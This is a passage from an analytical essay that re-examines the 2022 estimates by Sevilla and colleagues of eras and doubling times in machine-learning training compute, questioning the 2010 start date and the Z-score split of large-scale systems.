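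The gap is also too large to be explained by a kink in the trend at the start of 2010. At the fitted growth rates, a typical system should be only about five times above the old trend after a year and a half. A gap of 100 times would take a little over four years to build up, which would put the kink around 2007. Four systems are too few to establish that date, and moving to GPUs could alone have multiplied compute by 40 to 70, which would account for most of the gap.

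When AlexNet appeared, the table already included a larger system, a July 2012 entry with 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. This appears to be the network described in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), which was trained on 10 million images using 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. A developer with enough machines could therefore do very large runs without GPUs.

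### From a new method to faster growth

Early examples alone do not determine when the era began, because the year depends on the criterion. It would be 2005 if the criterion is the first use of GPUs, and 2009 if it is the first large network on a GPU. Sevilla and colleagues arrive at 2010 because they also require competitive results, a sensible condition but one of several they could have chosen. A stricter condition, such as beating every rival on a difficult task by a wide margin, would point to 2011 or 2012.

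A change in the compute trend may not require adoption across the field, though. The dataset covers notable systems, and there were only a handful a year around 2010, so a few laboratories could change the trend while most researchers carried on as before. This is the best reason to take the early GPU work seriously as evidence about compute, even if it was uncommon.

The pre-2012 history may explain how the fast period began but not why it lasted, because a switch to faster hardware raises compute only once. If researchers train for as long as before, a 40-fold speed-up adds 1.6 OOM, and growth then returns to its old rate unless something else changes. If notable systems made the switch gradually over three or four years, the gain would look much like the extra growth after 2010, but it could not keep compute growing at that rate until 2022. Better GPUs helped. Cireşan and colleagues found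 that their program ran two to three times faster after upgrading from a GTX 285 to a GTX 480. But developers also had to use many more GPUs, as OpenAI's post described.

Sevilla and colleagues chose the date from history, not by looking for the year that gave the most impressive change in slope, which avoids one kind of bias. But because the year was an input to the regressions, their results cannot confirm it.

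The case for 2012 rests on how many people AlexNet persuaded. Systems in the ImageNet competition had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's developers reported that its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Sevilla and colleagues reply that drastic improvements are not rare in machine learning, and the traffic-sign contest was won by an even larger ratio. But ImageNet was a much broader test with far more room for improvement, whereas Cireşan and colleagues already considered MNIST "an almost solved problem" in 2011. A large gain on varied photographs gave researchers in other areas more reason to think the method would work for them.

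Large training runs did spread after AlexNet. Epoch AI's table lists 26 systems from after AlexNet to the end of 2014, and 12 of them used more compute than AlexNet. These 12 came from New York University, Montréal, Oxford, Microsoft and Google, among others, and included both language and image-recognition systems. The timing fits the view that AlexNet set off wide adoption but does not prove it, because compute was already rising and many of these systems would probably have exceeded AlexNet's total anyway.

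The year 2012 is therefore the better label for when deep learning became a general approach rather than the speciality of a few groups. Even Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2022 paper with Sevilla and colleagues, did not use 2010 consistently. His summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute dated the deep-learning era from 2012 in the overview, put its emergence between 2010 and 2012 in the main text, and placed the change in slope around 2010 in the chart caption.

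## How the large-scale systems were separated from the rest

Sevilla and colleagues also claimed in their 2022 paper that a separate trend of very large systems began in late 2015. This claim is hard to assess because they sorted the systems by compute into large-scale and regular-scale groups, and any group chosen for high compute will lie above the rest.

### The two trends as reported

The paper's headline figures for the two groups are as follows.

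| | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010 to 2022 | September 2015 to 2022 |
| Systems | 72 | 16 |
| Doubling time (95% interval) | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) |
| Growth per year | 4.3× | 2.3× |
| Fitted line, start to end (FLOP) | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10²¹ to 8 × 10²³ |

The large-scale systems used far more compute, but their compute seems to have grown more slowly. The two intervals overlap between 7.7 and 9.0 months, so these figures alone do not establish that the growth rates differ.

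The overlap may come from a mix-up in the table, though. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, the regular-scale line would take about five and a half years to climb from 7 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so it must stop around 2015. The paper's detailed regressions also list 72 regular-scale systems with a doubling time of 5.7 months, but for 2012 to 2022 and with an interval of 4.9 to 6.7 months, which would not overlap with the large-scale one.

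Comparing the groups over the same years is fairer. For 2016 to 2022, the paper gives doubling times of 5.9 months (4.4 to 7.9) for 60 regular-scale systems and 10.7 months (7.9 to 25.6) for 19 large-scale ones. These intervals just touch, but the rates may still differ, because they could be equal only if both estimates were far off in opposite directions. The slopes are 0.61 and 0.34 OOM per year, and the interval widths suggest that the difference of 0.27 has a standard error of about 0.12. The growth rates therefore probably differ, if we take the two groups as given. The authors were more cautious and wrote that the slower growth might be noise, since they had so few large-scale systems.

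The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the compute gap between the large-scale systems and the rest. The gap is 10 to 100 times in the abstract, two orders of magnitude in the main text, and two to three orders of magnitude in the conclusion. Part of the reason may be that the gap changes over time. Between the 2016 to 2022 trend lines, it shrinks from 3.1 orders of magnitude at the start to 1.5 at the end, averaging 2.3. If the lines kept converging at that rate, they would meet in 2027.

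The first large-scale system was AlphaGo Fan, the version of DeepMind's Go program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. It used 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is about a tenth of the large-scale line's starting value and roughly two orders of magnitude above the regular-scale line. The two lines are three orders of magnitude apart because later systems determine where the large-scale line starts.

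### From a choice by eye to a threshold

Sevilla and colleagues separated the large-scale systems in the same way as the low outliers, first by eye and then with a Z-score threshold chosen to match. Written out, the Z-score is:

Z = (log₁₀ C − m) ÷ s

Here C is the system's training compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log₁₀ C among systems published around the same time. A system with a Z-score of at least 0.76 counts as large-scale.

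A rule like this makes the classification reproducible, but it isn't independent evidence that the large-scale systems are a distinct group. The authors chose the threshold to match their selection, so the two were almost certain to agree. Finding a distinct group above the threshold would have been evidence if they had chosen it before looking at the chart.

The threshold is also low, since 22% of values in a normal distribution (a bell curve) have a Z-score above 0.76. The cut-off of −2 for unusually small systems was much stricter, because only about 2% of a normal distribution lies below it. With an equally strict threshold for large systems, one would expect only about two of the 79 systems from 2016 to 2022 to count as large-scale.

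Some details of the rule vary. The comparison window is given as both 1.5 and two years, and Sevilla gave a different threshold, 0.72, in the discussion below his and his colleagues' LessWrong announcement. The number of systems in the large-scale group also varies, from 16 in the headline table to 19 in the detailed regressions and 20 in the revised appendix.

The authors applied the Z-score rule only to later years. They give the starting point as "after 2016", which cannot be quite right, since the group begins with AlphaGo Fan in 2015. In any period, some systems use much more compute than others published around the same time, so applying the rule to all years would have found large-scale systems throughout the history. The late-2015 start therefore comes partly from the decision about when to begin applying the rule. The Z-scores did not produce that date, though it is not entirely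 arbitrary, because the authors thought they saw a gap open up on the chart then.

The rule is also slightly easier to pass at the end of the dataset, because a system from early 2022 has only older neighbours, while one from 2018 has newer ones too. With a window of 1.5 years, the older neighbours precede the system by about nine months on average, which lowers their mean by about 0.4 OOM at the growth rate for all systems since 2016. Some systems from early 2022 will therefore qualify even though they would have failed with a full set of neighbours. These smaller systems flatten the large-scale line, though probably not by enough to explain most of its slower growth.

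StellaAthena, the commenter who questioned the choice of papers, also found the division "rather suspicious". It looked to her as if the authors had just relabelled a handful of the most expensive systems each year. She asked why the large-scale group left out large language systems such as Turing NLG, GShard and Switch. Another commenter, A Ray, agreed that they fitted better in that group.

Sevilla replied that the suspicion was reasonable and described the selection as "half intuition and half convenience". He still defended the division because he thought companies had abruptly raised their budgets for some flagship projects around 2016.

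### A Z-score for AlphaGo Fan

Epoch AI's current table of notable systems since 2010 has enough data to calculate a score for AlphaGo Fan as an example. Epoch AI does not publish this calculation, and the table differs from the 2022 dataset, so the result may not match the system's original score.

The table dates AlphaGo Fan to 1 October 2015. Counting AlphaGo Fan itself, it lists 42 systems from within 1.5 years of that date, starting with the first generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator, in June 2014 and ending with MoE-Multi, a translation system, in January 2017. Their log₁₀ compute has a mean of 18.20, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a standard deviation of 1.86. AlphaGo Fan's log₁₀ compute is 20.58, so:

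Z = (20.58 − 18.20) ÷ 1.86 ≈ 1.28

AlphaGo Fan qualifies as large-scale by a wide margin, and the length of the window makes little difference. With a two-year window, which contains 62 systems, its Z-score is about 1.4.

But AlphaGo Fan does not stand out much among its neighbours. In this group of 42, the threshold of 0.76 corresponds to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and ten systems are above it. One is Inception v3, a Google image-recognition network from December 2015. The same 42 systems fall within 1.5 years of it, and its Z-score is 0.97. None of the ten is two standard deviations above the mean, though Google's translation system is close at 1.95.

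Two of the ten are from 2014, before the supposed start of the new trend. The larger of these, a language system called SNM-skip, used 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP in December 2014, almost as much as AlphaGo Fan used ten months later. Its Z-score relative to the systems closest to it in time is 1.6, higher than AlphaGo Fan's. The rule would also have classified AlexNet as a large-scale system if applied to earlier years, since AlexNet has a Z-score of 0.95 among 23 systems.

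Whether a system counts as large-scale also depends on which other systems are in the database. If Epoch AI adds many small systems from 2015, the mean falls, which can make a borderline system large-scale. But the small systems also increase the standard deviation, which makes it harder to qualify, so the net effect depends on how many are added and how small they are.

### What a cut does to a single population

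Any cut by compute produces a higher group and a lower one, even if all the systems come from the same population. To see whether this could explain the large-scale trend, we can assume that notable systems follow one trend and that their log compute is normally distributed around it. We can then calculate what a cut at 0.76 would produce and compare it with the paper's results.

The cut leaves 22.4% of the systems above it and 77.6% below. The average Z-score of each group follows from the height of the bell curve at the cut, which is 0.299:

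- above the cut: 0.299 ÷ 0.224 ≈ 1.34
- below the cut: −0.299 ÷ 0.776 ≈ −0.39

The two group averages are therefore about 1.72 standard deviations apart. To convert this to orders of magnitude, we need to know how widely the systems scatter around their common trend. For all 79 systems from 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues report a doubling time of 6.7 months and an R² of 0.33. If the publication dates are spread evenly over those years, the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of about 1.35 OOM. The expected gap is then:

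1.72 × 1.35 ≈ 2.3 OOM

This equals the average gap between the two fitted lines. The next table adds the scatter within each group, estimated in the same way from the reported slopes and R² values.

| | Expected from one population | Regressions for 2016 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of systems that are large-scale | 22% | 24% (19 of 79) |
| Average gap between the groups | 2.3 OOM | 2.3 OOM |
| Change in the gap over time | none | from 3.1 to 1.5 OOM |
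| Scatter of the regular-scale systems | 1.0 OOM | 1.1 OOM |
| Scatter of the large-scale systems | 0.65 OOM | 0.4 OOM |

A single population therefore reproduces the share of large-scale systems and the average gap without a new trend. It also explains why the large-scale systems lie fairly close to their line, since the cut removes everything below a certain height. They lie even closer than the calculation predicts, but with 19 systems this could easily be chance.

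The simplest single-population account, with the same growth and scatter throughout, does not describe the data especially well. If the scatter stayed the same, the gap should have too, but it shrank. Chance may explain some of the shrinkage, and so might slower growth among the largest systems in a single population.

The match in the average gap means that a gap of this size is not evidence for two populations, but the match does not prove that there is only one. The overall scatter of 1.35 OOM comes from all the systems together, so if there were two populations, the distance between them would already have increased it. Two very compact groups with the same proportions and overall scatter would be about 3.2 OOM apart, so the observed gap of 2.3 OOM counts against that extreme case. Two broad populations that partly overlap could still produce the observed gap.

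It also assumes a bell-shaped distribution and a cut at a fixed distance from a straight line, whereas the actual rule uses a moving average. Neither assumption is exactly right, but small departures from them would not eliminate the gap.

Under this account, the gap between the groups grows as the sample becomes more varied. In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of its enlarged database, notable systems since 2010 typically lay about 1.8 orders of magnitude (OOM) from a single trend. With that much spread, the same cut would separate the groups by about 3.1 OOM, even if most of the newly added systems were small.

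### The undisturbed regular-scale trend

When the authors set the large-scale systems aside, the trend among the remaining systems continued after 2016 with no apparent break. They thought this supported treating the large-scale systems as a separate trend, and it is a better argument for doing so than the gap between the two groups.

Growth stayed about the same, with a doubling time of 5.3 months for all systems from 2010 to 2016 and 5.9 months for regular-scale systems from 2016 to 2022. This does not help to decide between one population and two, because removing the top fifth of a single population at every date lowers its trend line without changing the slope.

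The height of the line is more informative. Sevilla and colleagues removed large systems only from the later period, so if nothing had changed in 2016, the later line should have started about half an order of magnitude below the end of the earlier one. Instead, the later line for regular-scale systems starts at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the earlier line ends. With the large-scale systems put back, the later line starts at 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, half an order of magnitude above the end of the earlier one. We would expect this if the large systems were an addition to the existing trend.

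However, the earlier line rests on only 20 systems. The scatter around each line implies a standard error of about 0.6 OOM for the difference in height where the two meet, slightly more than the difference we are trying to detect. The continuity of the regular-scale trend is therefore very weak evidence for the authors' view.

They also argued that two trends could explain why OpenAI had found very fast growth up to 2017 and Lyzhov a stall afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues tested this by splitting their data at AlphaZero in December 2017. For all systems, the doubling time was 3.7 months between AlexNet and AlphaZero and 4.5 months afterwards. They offered two readings:

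- There was one trend, which slowed a little after 2017.
- There were two trends, and OpenAI had mixed them together, which made growth up to 2017 look faster than it was.

They preferred two trends, partly because OpenAI's single trend had failed to predict what happened after 2017. But that failure mostly concerns the largest systems, which are the ones Lyzhov had compared. For all systems together, the doubling-time intervals overlap, at 2.8 to 6.2 months before the split and 3.3 to 7.1 months after it, so there may have been no slowdown to explain.

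Both regressions give shorter doubling times than the 5.7 months for the whole period from AlexNet to 2022. This is possible only because the trend drops between the two periods, from 1 × 10²¹ FLOP at the end of the earlier line to 5 × 10¹⁹ at the start of the later one, twenty times lower. Compute did not fall twentyfold in December 2017, and the gap probably arises because a few very large systems near the end of the earlier period, including the AlphaGo programs, tilted that line upwards.

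The drop is only fivefold for regular-scale systems alone, which is a good reason to handle the largest systems separately when estimating growth over short periods. But an analyst might exclude them as outliers without concluding that they form a trend.

### The argument from corporate funding

A change in how companies paid for AI research would be a reason to expect two populations. Sevilla and colleagues argued that from 2016, companies were willing to spend much more on some projects than earlier trends would have predicted. They collected rough cost estimates for three systems:

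| System | Year | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | $35 million |
| AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II* | 2019 | $12 million |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4.6 million |

The authors suggested that the publicity around AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar might have justified the expense, and that OpenAI could hope to recover the cost of GPT-3 by selling access to it. If so, companies budgeted for these projects as flagships rather than as ordinary research.

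The explanation is plausible, but three cost figures are not enough to show that spending jumped. That would also require costs for the regular-scale systems and for the largest projects before 2016. Compute is a poor substitute for cost data, because a tenfold increase in compute might come from a larger budget, cheaper computing or both.

The cost estimates are also uncertain, and the authors warned that they did not know what the companies had actually spent. AlphaGo Zero's estimate is especially doubtful if Epoch AI's current figures are right. It supposedly cost nearly three times as much as AlphaStar, but those figures put its compute at less than 1% of AlphaStar's.

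Cost does not separate the groups neatly either. Sevilla and colleagues mention an estimate of $10 million for Google's T5 project, more than twice their figure for GPT-3, yet they consider T5-3B, one of the project's models, a borderline case. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the T5 estimate covers a whole project.

Corporate backing doesn't clearly separate the large-scale systems from the rest. The Transformer came from Google, but its training compute of 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP is below the regular-scale line for mid-2017. At most, corporate money made very large systems possible, which doesn't imply that there were two distinct kinds of project with few in between.

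Sevilla and colleagues largely accepted this. They wrote that without inside knowledge it was hard to tell whether the large projects continued an existing trend or belonged to a different category. In their online summary, they listed the three eras among the paper's "more speculative contributions" and asked how they could be sure that the large-scale trend was not just noise. They answered that other thresholds gave similar results, but applying different thresholds to a single population could also give similar results.

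### Looking for two peaks

If there were two distinct populations, the training compute of most systems, adjusted for growth over time, should cluster around one of two levels, with relatively few systems in between. Two broad populations might overlap so much that the clusters merged, but then it would be difficult to tell which population a given system belonged to.

The authors named 13 systems that could reasonably go in either group, including Libratus (a poker program), OpenAI Five (which plays the video game *Dota 2*), DALL-E (an image generator) and most of the language systems that StellaAthena had asked about. The large-scale group has only 19 or 20 systems, so this many borderline cases suggests that there was no clear gap between it and the rest.

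Epoch AI's current table allows a more direct check. Among the 42 systems around AlphaGo Fan, the counts for each order of magnitude from 10¹³ to 10²¹ FLOP are 1, 1, 2, 9, 6, 6, 10, 4 and 3. They show small peaks at 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹, but none at the top, where the large-scale systems should be. The lower peak is mostly language systems and the upper one mostly image systems, so the difference between them may just reflect the mix of fields.

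Three years is a long time for such a comparison, because the trend itself rises by almost two orders of magnitude over that period. Few large-scale systems existed that early, too. The year 2021 is a better test because the table lists 62 systems for that year alone.

| Training compute in 2021 (FLOP) | Systems |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 3 |
| 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ | 9 |
| 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 5 |
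| 10²¹ to 10²² | 12 |
| 10²² to 10²³ | 24 |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 6 |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 2 |

By mid-2021, the regular-scale line from the 2022 paper had reached about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP and the large-scale line about 4 × 10²³. The highest count in the table, 24 systems, falls between them, from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, where there should be a dip if the lines marked the centres of two distinct groups. Above that range, the counts fall as they would in the upper tail of a single group. Epoch AI added many of these systems after the 2022 paper, so the table does not show the data available at the time. But if two distinct groups existed in 2021, a larger sample should have made the gap between them clearer.

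Training compute does seem to have become more varied in the mid-2010s. The standard deviation of log compute is about 1.0 among the 23 systems around AlexNet and 1.86 among the 42 around AlphaGo Fan, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. Very large systems account for part of it, but the second group also includes some very small ones, such as a face detector trained with 7.6 × 10¹³ FLOP. The spread grew in both directions, which is different from a second trend appearing above the first.

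A formal test would subtract the growth trend from each system's log compute, then compare how well one bell curve and two fit the remainder, for instance by BIC. Sevilla and colleagues did not report such a test, and with 79 systems it might have been inconclusive. Epoch AI later avoided the problem by defining frontier systems as those among the ten largest when released, which does not depend on whether there are one or two populations.

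## Moving the threshold and the start date of the large-scale trend

If the large-scale systems follow a trend of their own, its growth rate should not depend much on the threshold or the years measured. When Sevilla and colleagues varied the threshold, the growth rate barely changed, although a single population of systems could produce the same stability. When they varied the dates, it changed a great deal, with compute doubling every 3.0 months up to December 2017 and every 8.7 months afterwards.

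### Lowering the threshold

The authors repeated their regressions for 2016 to 2022 with two lower Z-score thresholds.

| Threshold | Group | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) | Fitted line, start to end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | Large-scale | 20 | 10.3 months (7.6 to 21.9) | 3 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²³ |
| 0.76 | Regular-scale | 63 | 6.0 months (4.6 to 8.5) | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 1 × 10²² |
| 0.60 | Large-scale | 26 | 10.7 months (7.8 to 19.5) | 3 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²³ |
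| 0.60 | Regular-scale | 57 | 6.0 months (4.6 to 8.6) | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 9 × 10²¹ |
| 0.54 | Large-scale | 32 | 11.6 months (8.3 to 22.1) | 2 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²³ |
| 0.54 | Regular-scale | 51 | 6.7 months (4.9 to 9.9) | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10²¹ |

The lowest threshold makes the large-scale group 60% bigger but lengthens its doubling time by only 1.3 months. The authors call the differences small, and they are small compared with the intervals. These regressions cover 83 systems, whereas the main ones for the same years cover 79 and give a large-scale doubling time of 10.7 months at the usual threshold. The four extra systems change the doubling time about as much as lowering the threshold to 0.60 does.

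At all three thresholds, the regular-scale group grows faster than the large-scale group by about 0.25 OOM a year. The large-scale group's slower growth therefore doesn't depend on setting the threshold at exactly 0.76. But the three results are far from independent, because the 20 systems above the highest threshold also belong to the two larger groups. The other two thresholds are also both lower than 0.76. A higher one would have isolated the most extreme systems, though with so few of them the growth rate would have been very uncertain.

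### The borderline systems

The number of systems that change groups is more informative than the growth rates. Lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 is a change of 0.22 standard deviations, or a factor of two to three in training compute. If the groups were a hundredfold apart with little in between, such a small change should have added hardly any systems. It added 12, while a bell curve would put about six of the 83 in that range. The excess may be chance, or the authors may have picked 0.54 because it brought in particular systems. Either way, there is no sign of a gap just below 0.76.

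The paper's 13 borderline systems are:

- two from before 2018: NASv3, which came out of Google's Neural Architecture Search, and the poker program Libratus
- seven language systems: Megatron-LM, T5-3B, Turing NLG, GShard (dense), Switch, PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA
- four others: OpenAI Five, the image generators iGPT-XL and DALL-E, and ProtT5-XXL, which works on protein sequences

Epoch AI's current table has estimates for most of them. The next table compares eight of these estimates with the two lines that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to the data from 2016 to 2022. The estimates may differ from those the authors used, so the ratios are approximate.

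| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the regular-scale line | Below the large-scale line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASv3 | November 2016 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 200× | 4× |
| Libratus | August 2017 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 17× | 30× |
| T5-3B | October 2019 | 9.0 × 10²¹ | 12× | 11× |
| OpenAI Five | December 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² | 80× | 1.6× |
| Turing NLG | February 2020 | 1.6 × 10²² | 14× | 8× |
| GShard (dense) | June 2020 | 4.8 × 10²² | 25× | 4× |
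| DALL-E | January 2021 | 4.7 × 10²² | 12× | 5× |
| Switch | January 2021 | 8.2 × 10²² | 20× | 3× |

All eight lie between the lines, and T5-3B is almost exactly halfway. Errors in the compute estimates could easily move such systems across a threshold. Alex Lyzhov's comparison of record holders, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), put GShard (dense) at 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, about half of Epoch AI's figure. The paper's description of the bootstrap does not mention regrouping the systems after each random change to their compute. If the groups stayed fixed, the intervals leave out this uncertainty.

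Eleven of the 13 borderline systems date from September 2019 or later, which would explain why both groups grow more slowly at the lowest threshold. Moving these recent, fairly large systems out of the regular-scale group lowers the right-hand end of its line from 1 × 10²² to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and leaves the left-hand end unchanged. The same systems are fairly small for the large-scale group, so adding them lowers the right-hand end of that line too.

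### Why the growth rate barely moves

Suppose again that all notable systems belong to one population, scattered evenly around a single trend. The average log compute of the systems above a cut is then:

average log₁₀ C = a + b·t + λ·s

The common trend is a + b·t, s is the standard deviation around it in OOM, and λ is the selected systems' average distance above it in units of s. λ depends on the threshold but not on the date, and is 1.34 for a threshold of 0.76, 1.21 for 0.60 and 1.17 for 0.54. Changing the threshold therefore changes the height of the line through the selected systems but not its slope b, so data from a single population would pass the authors' check perfectly.

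By the same formula, with a scatter of 1.35 OOM, lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 should lower the large-scale line by 0.17 × 1.35 ≈ 0.23 OOM, a factor of 1.7. The reported line drops by a factor of about 1.5 at its start and 2 at its end, which agrees as well as the rounded figures allow. If the systems instead formed two well-separated groups, moving the threshold within the gap would not change the line, because the same systems would remain on each side.

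The formula gives both groups the same slope, but the large-scale systems grew more slowly at every threshold. This is consistent with a single population only if its largest systems slowed down relative to the rest. Whether and when they did depends on how growth varied over time.

### Splitting the data at 2016

With all systems included, the doubling time lengthened from 5.3 months before 2016 to 6.7 months from 2016 onward, a difference well within the noise. Leaving out the large-scale systems halves that difference.

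The large-scale doubling time of 10.7 months is much less certain, with an interval of 7.9 to 25.6 months. Over six years, the fast end of that interval would multiply compute by about 550, and the slow end, which is close to Moore's law, by only 7. Nineteen systems are enough to show that the largest systems used much more compute in 2022 than in 2016, but they are weak evidence of how much growth to expect in the following years.

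The label "2016" is imprecise for this group. Elsewhere in the paper, a regression that starts with AlphaGo Fan in September 2015 has the same 19 systems, line and doubling time as the one labelled "2016", so the two are almost certainly the same calculation. The paper reports no regression that starts the large-scale group earlier, so its checks do not test the late-2015 start.

### Splitting the data at AlphaZero

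For the split at AlphaZero, which the authors made to compare their results with those of OpenAI, they also estimated separate trends for the large-scale systems. (Their text dates AlphaZero to December 2018, but their table has the correct date, December 2017.)

| Period | Group | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) | Fitted line, start to end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlexNet to AlphaZero** | All | 31 | 3.7 months (2.8 to 6.2) | 1 × 10¹⁶ to 1 × 10²¹ |
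| | Regular-scale | 24 | 4.5 months (3.2 to 7.8) | 2 × 10¹⁶ to 1 × 10²⁰ |
| | Large-scale, from AlphaGo Fan | 7 | 3.0 months (2.1 to 3.5) | 2 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²³ |
| **AlphaZero to February 2022** | All | 62 | 4.5 months (3.3 to 7.1) | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 1 × 10²³ |
| | Regular-scale | 47 | 4.2 months (3.1 to 6.0) | 2 × 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²² |
| | Large-scale | 15 | 8.7 months (5.4 to 14.6) | 1 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ |
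| **Whole period** | All | 93 | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.8) | 8 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²² |
| | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months (5.0 to 6.8) | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10²² |
| | Large-scale, from AlphaGo Fan | 19 | 10.7 months (7.8 to 27.2) | 4 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²³ |

For all systems, growth is faster within each half than over the whole period, and the drop in level at the split explains only part of the difference. The first line climbs 5.0 OOM and the second 3.3, for a total of 8.3, but the line for the whole period climbs only 5.9. The drop accounts for 1.3 of the missing 2.4 OOM. The other 1.1 OOM arises because the line for the whole period starts higher than the first line and ends slightly lower than the second.

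The midpoints of the two shorter lines show long-run growth more directly. The first line's midpoint is at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in spring 2015, and the second's is at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in early 2020. Compute grew by 2.85 OOM in the 4.7 years between them, or 0.61 OOM a year. At that rate it doubles every 5.9 months, very close to the 5.7 months for the whole period. The short doubling times within each half are therefore weak evidence about long-run growth. Their intervals are also wide, and both include 5.7 months.

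The large-scale group changed much more. Its intervals before and after AlphaZero do not overlap, and the line drops thirtyfold at the split, from 3 × 10²³ to 1 × 10²² FLOP. A single exponential with a doubling time of 10.7 months describes neither half, because it averages over a very fast rise and a much slower one.

The early line calls for some caution because it is fitted to seven systems, several of them versions of DeepMind's Go program. Bootstrap intervals from so few systems tend to be too narrow. The classification also seems to have varied between regressions. The two halves together contain 22 large-scale systems, but the regression for the whole period has only 19, so at least three systems must have changed groups.

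The early line's starting value is also wrong. The line rises 1.2 OOM a year and ends at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in December 2017, so it should have been at about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP when AlphaGo Fan appeared, not 2 × 10¹⁷. The correct value is roughly twice AlphaGo Fan's estimated compute. The line would have been at 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP around September 2012, so it was probably extended back to AlexNet's date by accident.

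With the corrected value, the early large-scale line rises about 400-fold in just over two years. This does not look much like the start of a trend that jumps to a new level and then grows steadily. Companies may have needed a few projects to reach their new level of spending. If so, the trend's starting level depends heavily on which of those projects one counts.

### Two explanations for OpenAI's faster growth

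Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months for all systems in OpenAI's period, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Their doubling time for 2012 to 2022 was 5.7 months, so the difference from OpenAI's result comes mainly from the later data. Their two explanations were that a single trend slowed after 2017 and that OpenAI had mixed two trends together.

The authors wrote that either the longer period or the separation into two groups was enough to explain the difference. The longer period is enough, since all systems together have a doubling time of 5.7 months over the full decade. Separating the groups explains only about half of the difference. For OpenAI's period, it lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, which lowers the slope from 0.98 to 0.80 OOM a year, compared with 0.63 for the full decade.

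The authors' claim that two trends better predicted what happened after 2017 is easy to test roughly, by extending each line up to AlphaZero forward to February 2022 and comparing it with the end of the later line:

| Group | Extended from the earlier line (FLOP) | End of the later line (FLOP) | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²³ | about 120× |
| Regular-scale | 2 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²² | about 8× |
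| Large-scale | 3 × 10²⁸ | 6 × 10²³ | about 50,000× |

Setting the largest systems aside does make predictions for the rest much better. This is the best evidence for the authors' preference, but excluding a few outliers would give the same benefit. The large-scale trend predicts far worse than the single trend it was supposed to improve on. It seems to fit developments after 2017 well only because the authors estimated its ten-month doubling time using data from those years.

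Their other reason for preferring two trends was a jump in company spending around 2016. Even if spending did jump, that would explain why large-scale systems appeared but not why their growth later slowed.

### Lyzhov's stall

Lyzhov counted about ten doublings in the compute of the largest training run between 2015 and 2018, and less than one between 2018 and 2021. The two-trend explanation does not fully account for this stall. At the later large-scale rate of one doubling every 8.7 months, compute would have grown twelvefold in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but by Lyzhov's estimates it grew by half.

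The two results differ partly because they start from different levels. Lyzhov compared record holders, beginning with AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The later large-scale trend line starts far lower, at 1 × 10²² FLOP. Both results can be correct, because the other large systems were catching up with a slow-growing record.

Comparing records also makes the result sensitive to individual estimates. Lyzhov originally calculated 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaStar, about the same as AlphaGo Zero. A commenter pointed to an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴, which would have kept the largest run roughly on OpenAI's trend. That estimate was based on 600 agents each training for 14 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Lyzhov replied that the agents had trained one after another within those 14 days, and based the lower figure on DeepMind's later paper, which described 12 agents trained for 44 days each.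 A correction in the comments then lowered it to 6 × 10²² because Lyzhov had confused chips with boards. This put AlphaStar well below the record, so the stall remained.

### Possible causes of slower growth at the top

Sevilla and colleagues suggested four reasons why the large-scale systems might have grown more slowly than the rest:

- **Chip shortages.** From 2020 to 2022, chips were scarce and expensive. In Germany and Austria, graphics cards sold for up to three times the recommended price in 2021.
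- **Infrastructure.** Very large systems do not fit on one chip, so developers have to split them across many, which takes specialist engineers and custom software.
- **Budgets.** Growth becomes harder to sustain once a single run costs millions of dollars.
- **Secrecy.** Companies may not have published their largest systems.

The shortage came too late to explain a slowdown that began around 2018, though it may have prolonged the slowdown. Infrastructure and budgets fit the timing better. If prices had stayed the same, doubling compute every 3.4 months would have raised the cost of a run from GPT-3's estimated $4.6 million to $500 million in less than two years. The paper cites $500 million as the value of the cloud-computing credits OpenAI received from Microsoft.

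Both limits affect the largest training runs most, so they could slow growth among those runs while smaller projects kept growing, even if all the runs belonged to a single population. This fits Epoch AI's later finding that growth among the ten largest systems slowed around 2018. If developers kept some of their largest runs secret, the slowdown would be at least partly an illusion, and published data cannot rule this out.

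## How far the large-scale trend depends on the AlphaGo systems

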